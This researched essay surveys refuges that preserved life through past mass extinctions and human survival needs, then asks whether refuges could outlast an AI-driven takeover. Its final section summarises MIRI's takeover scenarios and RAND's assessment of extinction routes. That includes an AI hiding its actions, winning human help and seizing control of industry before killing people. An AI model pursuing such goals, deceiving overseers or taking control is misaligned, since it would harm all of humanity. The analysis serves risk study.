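*Lethally hot temperatures during the Early Triassic greenhouse* (Sun, Joachimski, Wignall and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the heat that followed the end-Permian extinction. The team measured oxygen isotopes in conodonts from South China, which then lay near the equator. Conodonts are the tooth-like fossils of small eel-like animals, and their ratio of heavy to light oxygen depends on the temperature of the water.

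The upper water warmed from 21 °C to 36 °C over about 800,000 years and then cooled. It reached a second peak of nearly 38 °C about 1.4 million years after the first, when the surface may have exceeded 40 °C. Most sea animals can't survive for long above 35 °C. Above that temperature, many plants lose more from a wasteful side reaction than they gain from photosynthesis, and few survive constant heat above 40 °C.

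Fossils fit these limits. Fish were common at higher latitudes but very rare near the equator, especially around the two peaks. Poor preservation probably doesn't explain this, because South China has plenty of the oxygen-poor mud that usually preserves fish well. On land, Sun and colleagues found almost no four-limbed animals between 30° north and 40° south. The size of this empty zone is uncertain. *Rapid riparian ecosystem recovery in low-latitudinal North China* gives a narrower band, from 15° north to about 31° south, and notes that this band may have been empty only during the hottest intervals.

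Leaving a refuge was dangerous because the heat came back. Some sea life recovered within about a million years of the extinction, but later pulses of heat killed several of the groups that had recovered fastest. A species was safer if part of its population stayed in the refuge while the rest spread out.

The refuges also changed. In Song and colleagues' reconstruction, the habitable band between overheated shallows and oxygen-poor deeper water narrowed during both pulses of the main extinction, and again around the second heat peak, when another extinction occurred. It widened in the cooler interval before that peak, mainly because oxygen returned to deeper water, and several groups diversified then. The band's depth changed too, so an animal that could not move up or down with it might have died even though the band never closed.

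Carbon dioxide should have fallen to its old level within about 100,000 years of each volcanic pulse, but the Early Triassic stayed hot for about five million years. *Early Triassic super-greenhouse climate driven by vegetation collapse* attributes this long heat to the loss of plants. It estimates that plant growth on land fell by about 70%, so plants buried much less carbon. Rock weathering, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, also slowed. Lithium isotope data in *Depressed chemical weathering inhibited climate stabilization after the end-Permian biocrisis* support this slowdown.

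If this explanation is right, the deaths outside the refuges prolonged the pressure on the survivors inside. Plants survived at high latitudes, such as in Siberia, and on high ground nearer the equator. They began to spread back only after about two million years, so a refuge that lasted one million years would have been too short-lived.

### Microbes that avoid oxygen

The strongest case of a lasting refuge began about 2.4 billion years ago. The air had contained almost no oxygen for roughly the first two billion years of Earth's history, but then oxygen from photosynthetic bacteria began to accumulate, and the air has contained it ever since. Oxygen poisons many of the microbes that evolved without it, yet microbes of this kind are still abundant in the mud of lakes and seas, in waterlogged soil and in the guts of animals.

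Mud protects them because other microbes use up the oxygen that seeps in. If these microbes consume oxygen at a steady rate *R* in each unit of mud, it reaches a depth of:

depth = √(2*mC*/*R*)

Here *C* is the concentration of oxygen in the water above, and *m* measures how quickly oxygen diffuses through mud. Oxygen often reaches only a few millimetres into coastal mud. If it reaches 3 mm, doubling the oxygen in the water would increase the depth to 4.2 mm. A tenfold rise would increase it to 9.5 mm, so a microbe 5 cm down would still have no oxygen.

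Heat keeps sinking into soil for as long as the surface stays hot, but oxygen gets no deeper into mud than the point where microbes use it up as fast as it arrives. The refuge also renews itself. Dead matter from algae and plants in the oxygen-rich world above sinks into the mud and feeds both the microbes that remove the oxygen and the microbes that oxygen harms. Animals need oxygen, but their guts became a new refuge for these oxygen-sensitive microbes.

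These microbes meet every requirement for an indefinite stay. Their food keeps arriving, a spoonful of mud can contain billions of them, and the oxygen outside levelled off, probably never exceeding about 35% of the air. Larger organisms would find this much harder, because few could feed and breed in a few centimetres of mud. Microbes also leave too few fossils to show how many species died out when oxygen first spread, so although this way of life survived, most species may not have.

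### Coral refuges in a warming sea

Heat is a growing threat to coral reefs. When the water is too warm, corals expel the algae that supply most of their food, which turns them white. This is called bleaching, and if the heat lasts, many of the corals die.

In *Future loss of local-scale thermal refugia in coral reef ecosystems* (2022), Dixon, Forster and colleagues estimated how long cooler reefs could remain refuges. They divided the world's reefs into more than 230,000 one-kilometre squares and projected the heat stress in each. They measured stress in degree heating weeks, which add up over 12 weeks how far the water is above the warmest month's normal temperature, ignoring excesses below 1 °C. For example, two weeks at 2 °C above that temperature count as 4 °C-weeks.

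A square counted as a refuge if stress above 4 °C-weeks occurred less than once every ten years on average, because coral communities usually need at least ten years to recover. The definition depends only on the place, not on how tolerant its corals are.

| Climate | Share of reef squares that are refuges | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2019 | 84% | – |
| 1.5 °C of global warming | 0.2% | 0 to 58% |
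| 2 °C of global warming | 0% | 0 to 45% |

The ranges are wide, so it is far from certain that nearly every refuge will disappear by 1.5 °C. But at 3 °C, no refuges remain in the projections.

A small amount of warming can have such a large effect because summers vary. Suppose the peak summer temperature at a reef varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, and corals bleach when it is more than 0.6 °C above today's average. They now bleach in about 7% of years, so the reef counts as a refuge. If the average rises by 0.6 °C, they will bleach in half the years.

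Cool water rising from the depths protects some reefs today, but Dixon and colleagues found that it would rarely be enough at 1.5 °C of warming. The few remaining refuges were in Polynesia and in the Coral Triangle around Indonesia. Reefs farthest from the equator were among the first to lose their refuges. Corals from warmer water might move there, as tropical animals did in the end-Permian seas. However, *Anthropogenic climate change will likely outpace coral range expansion* reports simulations in which new high-latitude reefs form centuries too late to shelter today's variety of tropical corals.

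Judged by its record up to 2022, Banco Capiro, a reef off Honduras, would have seemed a good refuge, but it then became hotter than most of its coral could tolerate. Guest (2026), in *A Caribbean bright spot coral reef exceeds thermal limits*, reports that the reef endured at least 12 °C-weeks of heat stress in four of the five years from 2017 to 2021, three times the threshold that Dixon and colleagues used. Living coral still covered about 45% of the reef before 2023. Heat stress then approached 20 °C-weeks in both 2023 and 2024, and coral cover fell to 4%.

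A newer global analysis by the Wildlife Conservation Society and Macquarie University is more encouraging. From more than 45,000 coral surveys, it identified about 166,000 square kilometres of reef, around a third of the total, with the strongest potential to persist. Fish Focus' *Landmark 50 Reefs+ study maps the future of coral reef survival* (2026) explains that some of these reefs avoid the heat, while others resist it or recover quickly. Off one part of Kenya, for example, coral cover fell from 44% to 27% in 2024 but recovered to 40% within a year, according to Terra Daily's *Vast areas of coral reef could resist climate change*.

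The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because Dixon and colleagues counted only reefs that avoid heat and the newer projections run only to 2050. In the Inside Climate News article *More Coral Reefs May Survive Climate Change Than Scientists Once Thought*, Alizee Zimmermann, who runs a reef charity in the Turks and Caicos Islands, says there is too little long-term data to be confident that the islands' reefs are resilient. Fast recovery helps only if reefs have time between heatwaves, and Derek Manzello of the US ocean agency NOAA says that reefs will now bleach almost every year.

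### Rainforests that shrank into fragments

In a much older case, the refuges kept shrinking. About 305 million years ago, during the Carboniferous period, swampy rainforest covered much of the tropical land that is now Europe and North America. As the climate there became cooler and drier, the forest broke into patches, mostly in wet valleys. These patches became smaller and farther apart, and within a few million years they had vanished from the region's fossil record.

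The fragments would have kept some species alive for a time, but the drying continued. The distance between fragments also meant that fewer plants and animals could cross to replace a local population that had died out. Amphibians suffered badly because they needed water to breed. Early relatives of reptiles and mammals did better because their eggs could survive on dry land. This trait was more useful to them than a wet valley because it let them live in the drier country outside.

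Similar rainforests survived in what is now China, which the drying did not affect in the same way. They lasted about 50 million years longer, so China was a far better refuge than the wet places that remained in the drying region. But surviving that long did not protect them from the different pressure that destroyed them in the end-Permian extinction.

### Moa and the spread of people

An expanding intelligent species differs from heat or drought because it searches for what it wants and finds ways to reach it. The extinction of the moa, large wingless birds of New Zealand, is one of the best-studied examples. Polynesians settled the islands in about the 13th century, and all the moa were gone within a few centuries.

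*Ecological dynamics of moa extinctions reveal convergent refugia* (Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues, 2024) reports hundreds of thousands of simulations of climate, people and six moa species, checked against fossils. The species differed in how fast they bred and where they lived, but their ranges probably shrank in similar ways. The last populations most likely lived in cold mountains, which were poor habitat for most moa. Moa probably lasted longest there because people generally reached the mountains last and used them least.

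Moa bred so slowly that even light hunting could kill birds faster than surviving young replaced them. A population shrinking by 5% a year would fall from 10,000 birds to 10 in about 135 years.

People also reached some areas later than others. According to the model in *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity*, they spread quickly across the North Island from the north-west, and probably more slowly across the South Island from the east coast. Hunters therefore reached remote mountain valleys later and visited them less often, which gave the animals there more time.

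Neither advantage was permanent. The formulas above assume that *k* stays the same, but people can reduce it by making paths or learning where the birds nest. If the pressure doubles and the refuge's advantage halves every *D* years, the refuge gains only half as much time as it would with a constant *k*. For a tenfold advantage, that is 1.7 doublings of the pressure instead of 3.3.

Tomlinson and colleagues found that the moa's last refuges are still sanctuaries for New Zealand's remaining flightless birds. By the 1980s, the kākāpō, a flightless parrot, and the takahē, a large relative of the coot, survived on the two main islands only in small mountainous areas where moa had also lasted longest. Both birds are much smaller than most moa were, which may have made them less attractive to hunters. Isolation alone has not secured their future, and conservationists have moved many of them to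 safer places. People can also decide to end a pressure they cause, but not one like volcanic heat.

Payne and colleagues report that the modern extinction of sea animals is strongly biased against large species, which makes it an outlier compared with both the five big mass extinctions and recent quiet intervals. The modern figures describe species under threat, many of which may yet survive. Because the comparison covers sea animals, it doesn't conflict with the loss of the large dinosaurs on land. Among land mammals, size generally made no difference to extinction risk until the Pleistocene, the age of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago.

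Hunting is an obvious explanation for the bias, since a large animal provides more meat and usually breeds more slowly. But large animals also need more food and space, so habitat loss would put them at greater risk even if nobody hunted them.

### Survivors that died out later

A species can outlast the conditions that caused a mass extinction and still die out later. Jablonski called lineages (clades) that survive a mass extinction but then die out or never recover "dead clades walking". In *Survival without recovery after mass extinctions* (2002), he found that after four of the five big mass extinctions, about 10 to 20% of the surviving marine genera died out in the next geological stage, which typically lasts a few million years. This was significantly more than in the stages before the extinctions.

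Continued bad conditions could have caused some of these losses, as returning heat may have done in the Early Triassic. But a genus reduced to one or two species is also more likely to die out by chance, so the rate of delayed extinction can rise even if conditions return to normal. New rivals or predators may also have reached the survivors' old habitats first.

Having many survivors did not guarantee later success either. Stewart Edie, Katie Collins and Jablonski catalogued clams, oysters and their relatives from before and after the end-Cretaceous extinction. According to the University of Chicago's *How does life rebound from mass extinctions?* (2025), about three-quarters of the species died out, but almost every way of life, such as tunnelling in mud or cementing the shell to rock, survived. The researchers thought this was extremely unlikely to be chance, because some ways of life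 had only one or two species beforehand. If each species independently had a 25% chance of surviving, a way of life with two species would have had a 44% chance of keeping at least one.

Genera in which many species survived often did not become the most diverse later, and ways of life that were crowded with survivors did not necessarily stay crowded. The researchers had also expected the groups with the most survivors to dominate the modern sea floor. Jablonski said that mammals may have diversified because the extinction removed their competitors, but that the marine ecosystem did not recover in this way.

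## Which survival traits humans share

Humans would have been poor candidates to survive the end-Cretaceous extinction, judging by their bodies alone. Almost no land animal heavier than 5 kg seems to have survived, and an adult human weighs more than ten times that. People also have to keep their bodies warm all year and can't go into torpor.

Because humans cannot enter torpor, they use up stored fat quickly. An adult with 10 kg of body fat to burn has about 77,000 kcal, which lasts 37 days at 2,100 kcal a day. Some small mammals hibernate at 5% of their resting metabolic rate. If people could do the same, they would burn about 75 kcal a day instead of a resting 1,500, and the same fat would last almost three years, longer than the darkness in the dust simulations.

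Humans also breed slowly. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, cite an average of 5.8 live births per woman across 81 small-scale societies. Even the fastest-growing human populations grow by only about 4% a year, doubling in about 18 years. A hazard that killed an extra 5% of people every year would eventually wipe them out, much as light hunting could wipe out the moa. Slow breeding matters less in a short catastrophe, because people live a long time. A 20-year-old could wait out ten bad years and still have children, but a shrew does not live that long.

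Humans' clearest advantages are their numbers and range. More than eight billion people live in climates from Arctic coasts to deserts, so a regional disaster can't kill them all. If only one person in a million survived a global disaster, there would still be 8,000 people. But a few hundred survivors in one valley would have better prospects than 8,000 scattered evenly over the land, because each of the 8,000 would be alone in an area nearly the size of Wales and few would ever find a partner.

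People can eat seeds, roots, fish, insects and fungi, which include most of the foods that may have kept animals alive after the impact. They can't digest wood, though they can grow mushrooms on it. But wheat, rice and maize supply more than two-fifths of the calories people eat, so a failure of all three would affect nearly every country at once.

Humans differ most from the earlier survivors in their ability to plan. A turtle that lived through the impact winter happened to have the right body and habits. People can work out what a disaster would do, then store food, build shelter or move before it comes.

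### What technology can replace

Most of the protections described so far have a technical substitute, but each substitute needs supplies.

| Protection in other survivors | Human substitute | What the substitute needs |
|---|---|---|
| Burrows and water | Cellars and bunkers | Warning, ventilation, a way to remove heat |
| Torpor and dormancy | Stored food | Stocks gathered beforehand, dry storage, defence against thieves |
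| Food chains based on detritus | Mushrooms, food made from chemicals | Dead wood or fuel, equipment, skilled people |
| Tolerance of low oxygen | Oxygen made by splitting water | Electricity, spare parts, trained operators |
| Tolerance of heat or cold | Clothing, heating, air conditioning | Fuel or electricity, repairs |
| Living in a habitable region | Migration | Transport, fuel, somewhere that will let people in |

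Nuclear submarines already combine several of these traits. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) describes them as able to supply energy, oxygen and fresh water for years.

American submarine crews of over 100 can stay submerged for more than 90 days, according to Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). Food usually limits a patrol well before the reactor does.

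A turtle grows its own shell, but humans depend on equipment that wears out and that each generation has to learn to repair. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimates that modern tools such as vehicles and computers last around ten years. A sealed refuge that has to last longer than that needs a large stock of spares, or people who can make replacements.

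### Food for 1,000 people

Relief agencies plan for an average of about 2,100 kcal per person a day. Dry grain and beans hold roughly 3,500 kcal per kilogram, so each person needs about 600 g a day. An active mammal weighing 100 g needs about 35 kcal a day, or 10 g of the same food.

| | Food per day | 1,000 individuals for 5 years | 1,000 individuals for 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 600 g | 1,095 tonnes | 21,900 tonnes |
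| 100 g mammal | 10 g | 18 tonnes | 365 tonnes |

The small mammal eats about ten times as much as a person per kilogram of body weight. But whether a population can keep breeding depends on how many animals it has, and the food for 1,000 people would support 60,000 of these mammals.

The main obstacle to feeding a refuge for a century is storage life rather than quantity, since a single medium-sized cargo ship could carry the 21,900 tonnes of food. *World ships* (2020), a review of plans for spacecraft that would travel for centuries, reports that researchers ruled out dried food because its vitamins deteriorate, and chose farming instead. Stored food could supply a refuge for five years, but a refuge meant to last a hundred would have to grow its own.

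If the sky is dark, the farm needs lamps. A diet of 2,100 kcal a day equals a steady 100 watts. If lamps and crops together turn about 1% of the electricity into edible energy, each person needs 10 kilowatts, and 1,000 people need 10 megawatts. Nearly all of that ends up as heat, which an underground refuge has to get rid of. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* suggests removing the heat with networks of pipes and choosing sites near flowing groundwater or in ice. It also proposes making food chemically.

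### How many people are enough

Many estimates of the smallest workable population come from space planners, because nobody can join a spacecraft after it leaves. *World ships* reviews several, including estimates by the anthropologists John Moore and Cameron Smith. Marin and Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage in *Computing the minimal crew* (2018). Salotti calculated the workforce for a settlement on Mars. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* cites another Mars simulation, and *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* gives a rule from conservation biology.

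| Source | Method | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Mars simulation | Colony stays at 10 or more people, or soon recovers, for 28 years | 22 |
| Moore | Simulated marriages, births and deaths in small groups | 80–150 |
| Marin and Beluffi | Simulated births and deaths under strict breeding rules | 98 |
| Salotti | Work needed compared with time available | 110 |
| Conservation rule | Long-term genetic variation | 2,500–5,000 |
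| Cameron Smith | Population genetics, with an allowance for a disaster on the way | 10,000 (14,000–44,000 to be entirely safe) |

The estimates differ so much partly because they use different measures of success. Keeping ten people alive for 28 years is far easier than delivering a genetically diverse population after several centuries.

Small populations lose genetic variation by chance, and relatives increasingly have children together. If no new variation arises, the share that remains after *t* generations is:

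share kept = (1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))ᵗ

The effective population size, *N*ₑ, is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. Under the conservation rule, *N*ₑ should be at least 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term. To reach a given *N*ₑ, a real population usually needs to be five to ten times that size, because some individuals have many young and others none. With an *N*ₑ of 50, a population keeps 96% of its variation after four generations, or about a century, but only 67% after 40 generations. With an *N*ₑ of 500, it keeps 96% after 40 generations.

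Marin and Beluffi reached a much lower number by controlling who could have children and when. These rules mattered more than the starting size. When women averaged two children regardless of population, even a crew of 14,000 died out by about year 1,300, because two births per woman are too few to replace everyone. A crew of 150 lasted the whole voyage when women could have children over a wider range of ages and births could rise to three per woman whenever the ship had room. With inbreeding forbidden, 25 couples failed about half the time, and 98 people were enough in every run. The simulation leaves out harmful mutations and the chance loss of genes, so 98 is a lower limit.

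Salotti's minimum has nothing to do with genes. It is the point at which a group has enough working time to make everything it needs. Treating all the work as one task, the condition is:

*r* / *n*^α < 0.3125 years

Here *r* is the time one person living alone would need for a year's work, *n* is the number of people, and α measures how much sharing helps. Salotti considers 0.3125 of living time available for work. If α is 0.5 and a lone settler would have about 10.5 times as much work as time to do it, the minimum is 110 people. Doubling the work raises the minimum to 440. Lowering α to 0.4 without changing the work raises it from 110 to about 360. The figure of 110 therefore depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has tested on Mars.

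The technical minimum also depends on how people live. Beckstead quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that 100 people could not support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. Hanson suggested stocking a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. A hundred of them might manage in a habitable landscape, but they could not make pumps and air filters for a sealed bunker, where a broken filter could kill everyone within days. The genetic problem is less urgent because it takes generations to become serious, and frozen sperm and eggs could ease it.

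Human populations have recovered from very low numbers. Hamilton and colleagues studied Brazilian indigenous societies after contact with outsiders brought epidemics and violence. Among 128 groups, the median low point was 108 people, and a few groups apparently recovered from fewer than ten. In simulations without inbreeding, the risk of extinction within a century was 98% for a population of two and close to zero for populations of more than 500.

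These recoveries make the larger minimums look too high for survival over a century or so, but the data come only from societies that survived. About three-quarters of Brazil's known societies died out after colonisation began. Some of the growth also came from immigration and groups merging, which people in an isolated refuge could not rely on.

### The disputed bottleneck

From the genomes of 3,154 living people, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, inferred that human ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between about 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. If so, this small population survived for almost 5,000 generations. By the formula above, it would have kept only about 15% of its original variation, apart from what new mutations added.

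Their method, FitCoal, counts how many genetic variants occur in one sampled chromosome, in two, in three and so on, and searches for the population history that best fits those counts. But different histories can produce almost the same counts. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, constructed a history with only a mild decline and gave FitCoal the counts that history would produce. FitCoal inferred a severe crash, while two other methods recovered roughly the right history. Cousins and Durvasula, in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model with the crash fits the real data worse than one without it.

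The original team replied in July 2026. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026) reports that FitCoal calculates the expected counts much more accurately than mushi, the program Deng and colleagues used to construct their alternative history. FitCoal also recovered a severe bottleneck from simulated data that contained one. But that test doesn't address the critics' main objection, that FitCoal might detect a bottleneck where none occurred. The bottleneck remains unproven, and it is weak evidence that 1,280 people would be enough.

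### People who lived through Toba

The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago was probably the largest humans have experienced. Some researchers argued that it caused a volcanic winter and nearly wiped out our species.

Archaeologists found microscopic glass from the Toba eruption at Pinnacle Point, a rock shelter on the South African coast almost 9,000 km from the volcano. The glass probably settled within about two weeks, so it marks a precise moment in the deposits. ASU News' *Research shows humans thrived through Toba super-volcanic eruption* (2018) reports that people lived there continuously before and after it fell. Smith, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Thrived in South Africa through the Toba Eruption*, credit the region's rich resources and the adaptability of modern humans. Shellfish would have been a more reliable food than inland plants and game. The deposits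 probably can't rule out an absence of a year or two, but they show that the eruption did not end human life there. The title of Clarkson, Harris and colleagues' *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (2020) states a similar result for a region much closer to the volcano.

However, the eruption may have been only a mild test. *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption* (Park, Lane and colleagues, 2026) examines yearly layers of mud in Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania. The layers record a drought and slight cooling that lasted less than two years. The cooling can't have exceeded 1 °C, and the paper's best estimate of the maximum is about 0.5 °C. The paper cites an ice-core estimate that Toba released around 200 million tonnes of sulfur. The recent estimate for the Chicxulub impact is more than 300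 times as large. Pinnacle Point shows that a varied coastal diet can support people through a modest shock, but it provides little evidence about surviving an impact winter.

### Refuges for a catastrophe that ends

A refuge helps people most when the danger outside is temporary. Beckstead considers disasters that could block sunlight and cut food production, such as an asteroid impact, a huge eruption or a nuclear war. A well-stocked group might survive until farming became possible again. Such a refuge would save few lives for its cost, but it could make so many future generations possible that the cost per generation would be low.

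Existing shelters hold too little food for a long winter. Beckstead reports that Switzerland's communal bunkers stock enough food for about four and a half months, and that government and private shelters generally stock enough for no more than about a year.

A refuge would decide the outcome only if a catastrophe happened, the people inside survived it, and they could rebuild when the people outside could not do so on their own. Suppose a severe enough catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening per century, the occupants have a 50% chance of surviving it, and everyone else then has a 2% chance of failing to recover. The refuge would make the difference in one century out of 10,000.

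Beckstead thinks the last condition would rarely hold. Many disasters would leave plenty of survivors outside the refuge, and some would kill the people inside it too. After most disasters between these extremes, there would be far more food in grain stores, shops, herds and fisheries than in any bunker. A small armed group that seized a grain store could survive just as well as people in a refuge. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live in isolation and know how to manage without industry.

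The disasters most likely to leave no survivors outside refuges are an engineered pandemic and a cobalt bomb, a hypothetical nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radiation. Beckstead doubts that either could reach everyone. After a cobalt bomb, people would also have to stay in a refuge for a very long time. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 52 years, far longer than today's food stocks would last.

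Beckstead sees more promise in a refuge's isolation and organisation than in its supplies. Scattered survivors might struggle to find each other, while people in a refuge would already have food, tools and useful skills in one place. Even so, Beckstead suspects governments would do more good by spending money on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or on ways to expand food production quickly in a crisis, than on refuges.

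An inhabited island avoids some of these problems because it has farms, families and a working society. New Zealand's five million people far exceed every minimum in the table above. The surrounding sea moderates the cold. In Brugger and colleagues' mildest impact simulation, the sea surface cooled only about a third as much as the land. Crops would still fail in near-total darkness, so islands would be better refuges in a nuclear or volcanic winter that leaves some sunlight.

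*Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor* summarises research in which Boyd and Wilson assessed 38 island nations using crop models, food supplies and other measures of resilience. The Independent reports that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands came out best. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* also ranks Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest as refuges from a pandemic, for which isolation matters more than climate.

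New Zealand could probably feed its people through a nuclear winter, but it relies heavily on imported refined fuel and makes too few essential components. Harvests could therefore fall even where crops survived, if tractors and trucks stopped running. Fuel reserves would delay this, but if trade were interrupted for long, the country would need to produce its own fuel and spare parts.

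## Whether a refuge could outlast an AI-driven transformation of the planet

Bunkers and islands make most sense against a disaster that ends. Some AI researchers fear one that might not end, in which AI systems more capable than people take control of industry and expand it until the Earth is uninhabitable. The history of life suggests a hopeful reply, which runs as follows:

1. Refuges preserved some life in every past mass extinction.
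2. Humans can obtain whatever made those refuges work.
3. An AI-driven transformation would leave places where a refuge could work.
4. It would leave them for long enough.

So some humans would survive.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. People might also survive for a reason other than their own refuge, such as protection by the AI systems.

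### The feared transformation

The best-known version of this fear comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book argues that developers can't reliably choose the goals an AI system acquires in training, so a superhuman AI would probably pursue something unrelated to human welfare. It could harm people without hating them, just as people clear orangutans' forests for the land even though most people wish orangutans well.

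MIRI's *The Problem* describes three ways such an AI could kill everyone. It could take the air, water, sunlight and materials people need. It could kill people because they might build another superhuman AI with different goals. Or it could build self-replicating machinery so quickly that the heat and waste made the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon.

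Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book's online supplement (*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*) that an AI could use the oceans to cool its computers until the water boiled away, and could turn the Earth's matter into probes bound for other stars.

No AI system can do this today. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all (if the worst fears come true)* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control. A critique in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard it is to give AI systems safe goals, or whether an AI with bad goals would defeat humanity. A refuge would matter only if an AI ended up with bad goals and defeated humanity, so it makes sense to test the four premises on that assumption.

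### Lineages and chosen species

Life has survived every mass extinction, but refuges may have mattered less than premise 1 implies. Fossils rarely show whether a place, a trait or luck saved a group. The unbroken record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because observers can exist only if life survived every extinction in their past, however unlikely that was.

A larger problem is that the argument draws a conclusion about one species from a premise about lineages. Longrich and colleagues estimate that a randomly chosen North American mammal species had only about a 7% chance of surviving the Chicxulub impact. Premise 1 would be true even if every large land animal had died in each mass extinction.

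A good reply is that humans are not a random species, since they are unusually numerous and widespread and can prepare for a disaster. But this moves the argument from the fossil record to human abilities, which are the subject of premise 2.

### What a refuge would have to supply for itself

Technology can replace most of what protected the survivors of past mass extinctions, but the equipment comes from an industrial economy, which the AI systems would control in this scenario. Nobody outside would send a refuge more spare parts once its supply ran out.

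A village of subsistence farmers could manage without factories, but not if the climate became unfit for crops. A sealed bunker could survive that change in climate, but only until its pumps and filters failed. Avoiding both problems would take a sealed community of perhaps thousands of people, with its own power, farms and workshops. Such a community is physically possible, but nobody has built one. Premise 2 is therefore reasonable for a refuge that has to last a few years, but unproven for one that has to last a century.

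### How hard it would be to kill everyone

The size and spread of the human population would still be a serious obstacle to an AI that set out to exterminate people. RAND, an American research institute, studied this in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove its starting hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for any scenario to clearly lead to extinction.

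| Method | Could it kill everyone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland |
| Engineered diseases | Plausibly | A combination could kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves |
| Carbon dioxide | No | People could move, if necessary to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in a large enough amount | A few hundred million tonnes would leave nowhere cool enough |

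Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. Refuges would therefore help a great deal against the first three methods, but much less against the fourth, because the gases spread everywhere and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without people. The last requirement gives a refuge its best chance. If an attack also brought down the power stations and chip factories that the AI depended on, the AI might stop working before it reached the last isolated groups.

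The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that an AI would not have to kill everyone at the start. Its example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people, after which a country of nine million surrendered. An AI could likewise take control first, then cause extinction by any means over any length of time. As one reader complained, the reply names no concrete method that RAND had missed, but its point about time still matters. An AI that already ran its own mines, factories and power stations would meet Vermeer's fourth condition, so isolation would delay the AI but not stop it.

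We can also learn little from RAND's study about extinction as a side effect. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is probably right for an economy of today's size. But carelessness in an economy thousands of times larger could release dangerous amounts of gas. Roughly 9,000 tonnes of sulfur hexafluoride, a very strong greenhouse gas used in electrical equipment, already escape each year. If the leaks doubled every year, they would add up to about 300 million tonnes in 15 years.

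### How fast automated industry could double

Factories can't multiply quickly today because there wouldn't be enough workers to staff them. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, growth would depend on how fast the whole system could copy itself.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates this speed from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do. With the production methods of 2017 and robots in place of workers, output could double roughly every year. Allowing for construction time, it would double in well under two years. If half of all output went to other uses, it would double every 20 months, and without fossil fuels, closer to every two years. The first doublings would be slower because the robots don't exist yet. Electricity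 generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests faster growth. It argues that a robot could pay for itself in less than six months, so the number of robots might double in a matter of months. It uses living things as a guide to the highest possible speed, and duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days. The comparison is generous, since duckweed builds itself from air, water and a few dissolved minerals, while a robot needs refined metals and chips. Energy would also hold growth back. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology, and a solar panel today takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it.

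Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth, as the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to much faster growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. It found that most were unlikely to be decisive, but it also concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. Binder's figures are best read as conditional on AI being able to do all the work. In that case, a doubling time of one to two years is a reasonable estimate, but a doubling time of a few days is speculation.

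### Whether any habitable place would remain

Premise 3 depends on how many times industry could double before it filled or overheated the planet. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), and nearly all of it ends up as heat. This heat averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with about 240 from absorbed sunlight.

If energy use rose 300-fold, or 8.2 doublings, and the energy came from nuclear power, the heat released would add about 12 watts per square metre. Climate scientists usually estimate about 0.8 °C of eventual warming for each extra watt per square metre, so the planet would warm by about 9 °C, roughly as much as in the end-Permian extinction. People could still live near the poles. But if warming stayed proportional to the added heat, the next doubling would add another 9 °C, and the one after that another 18 °C.

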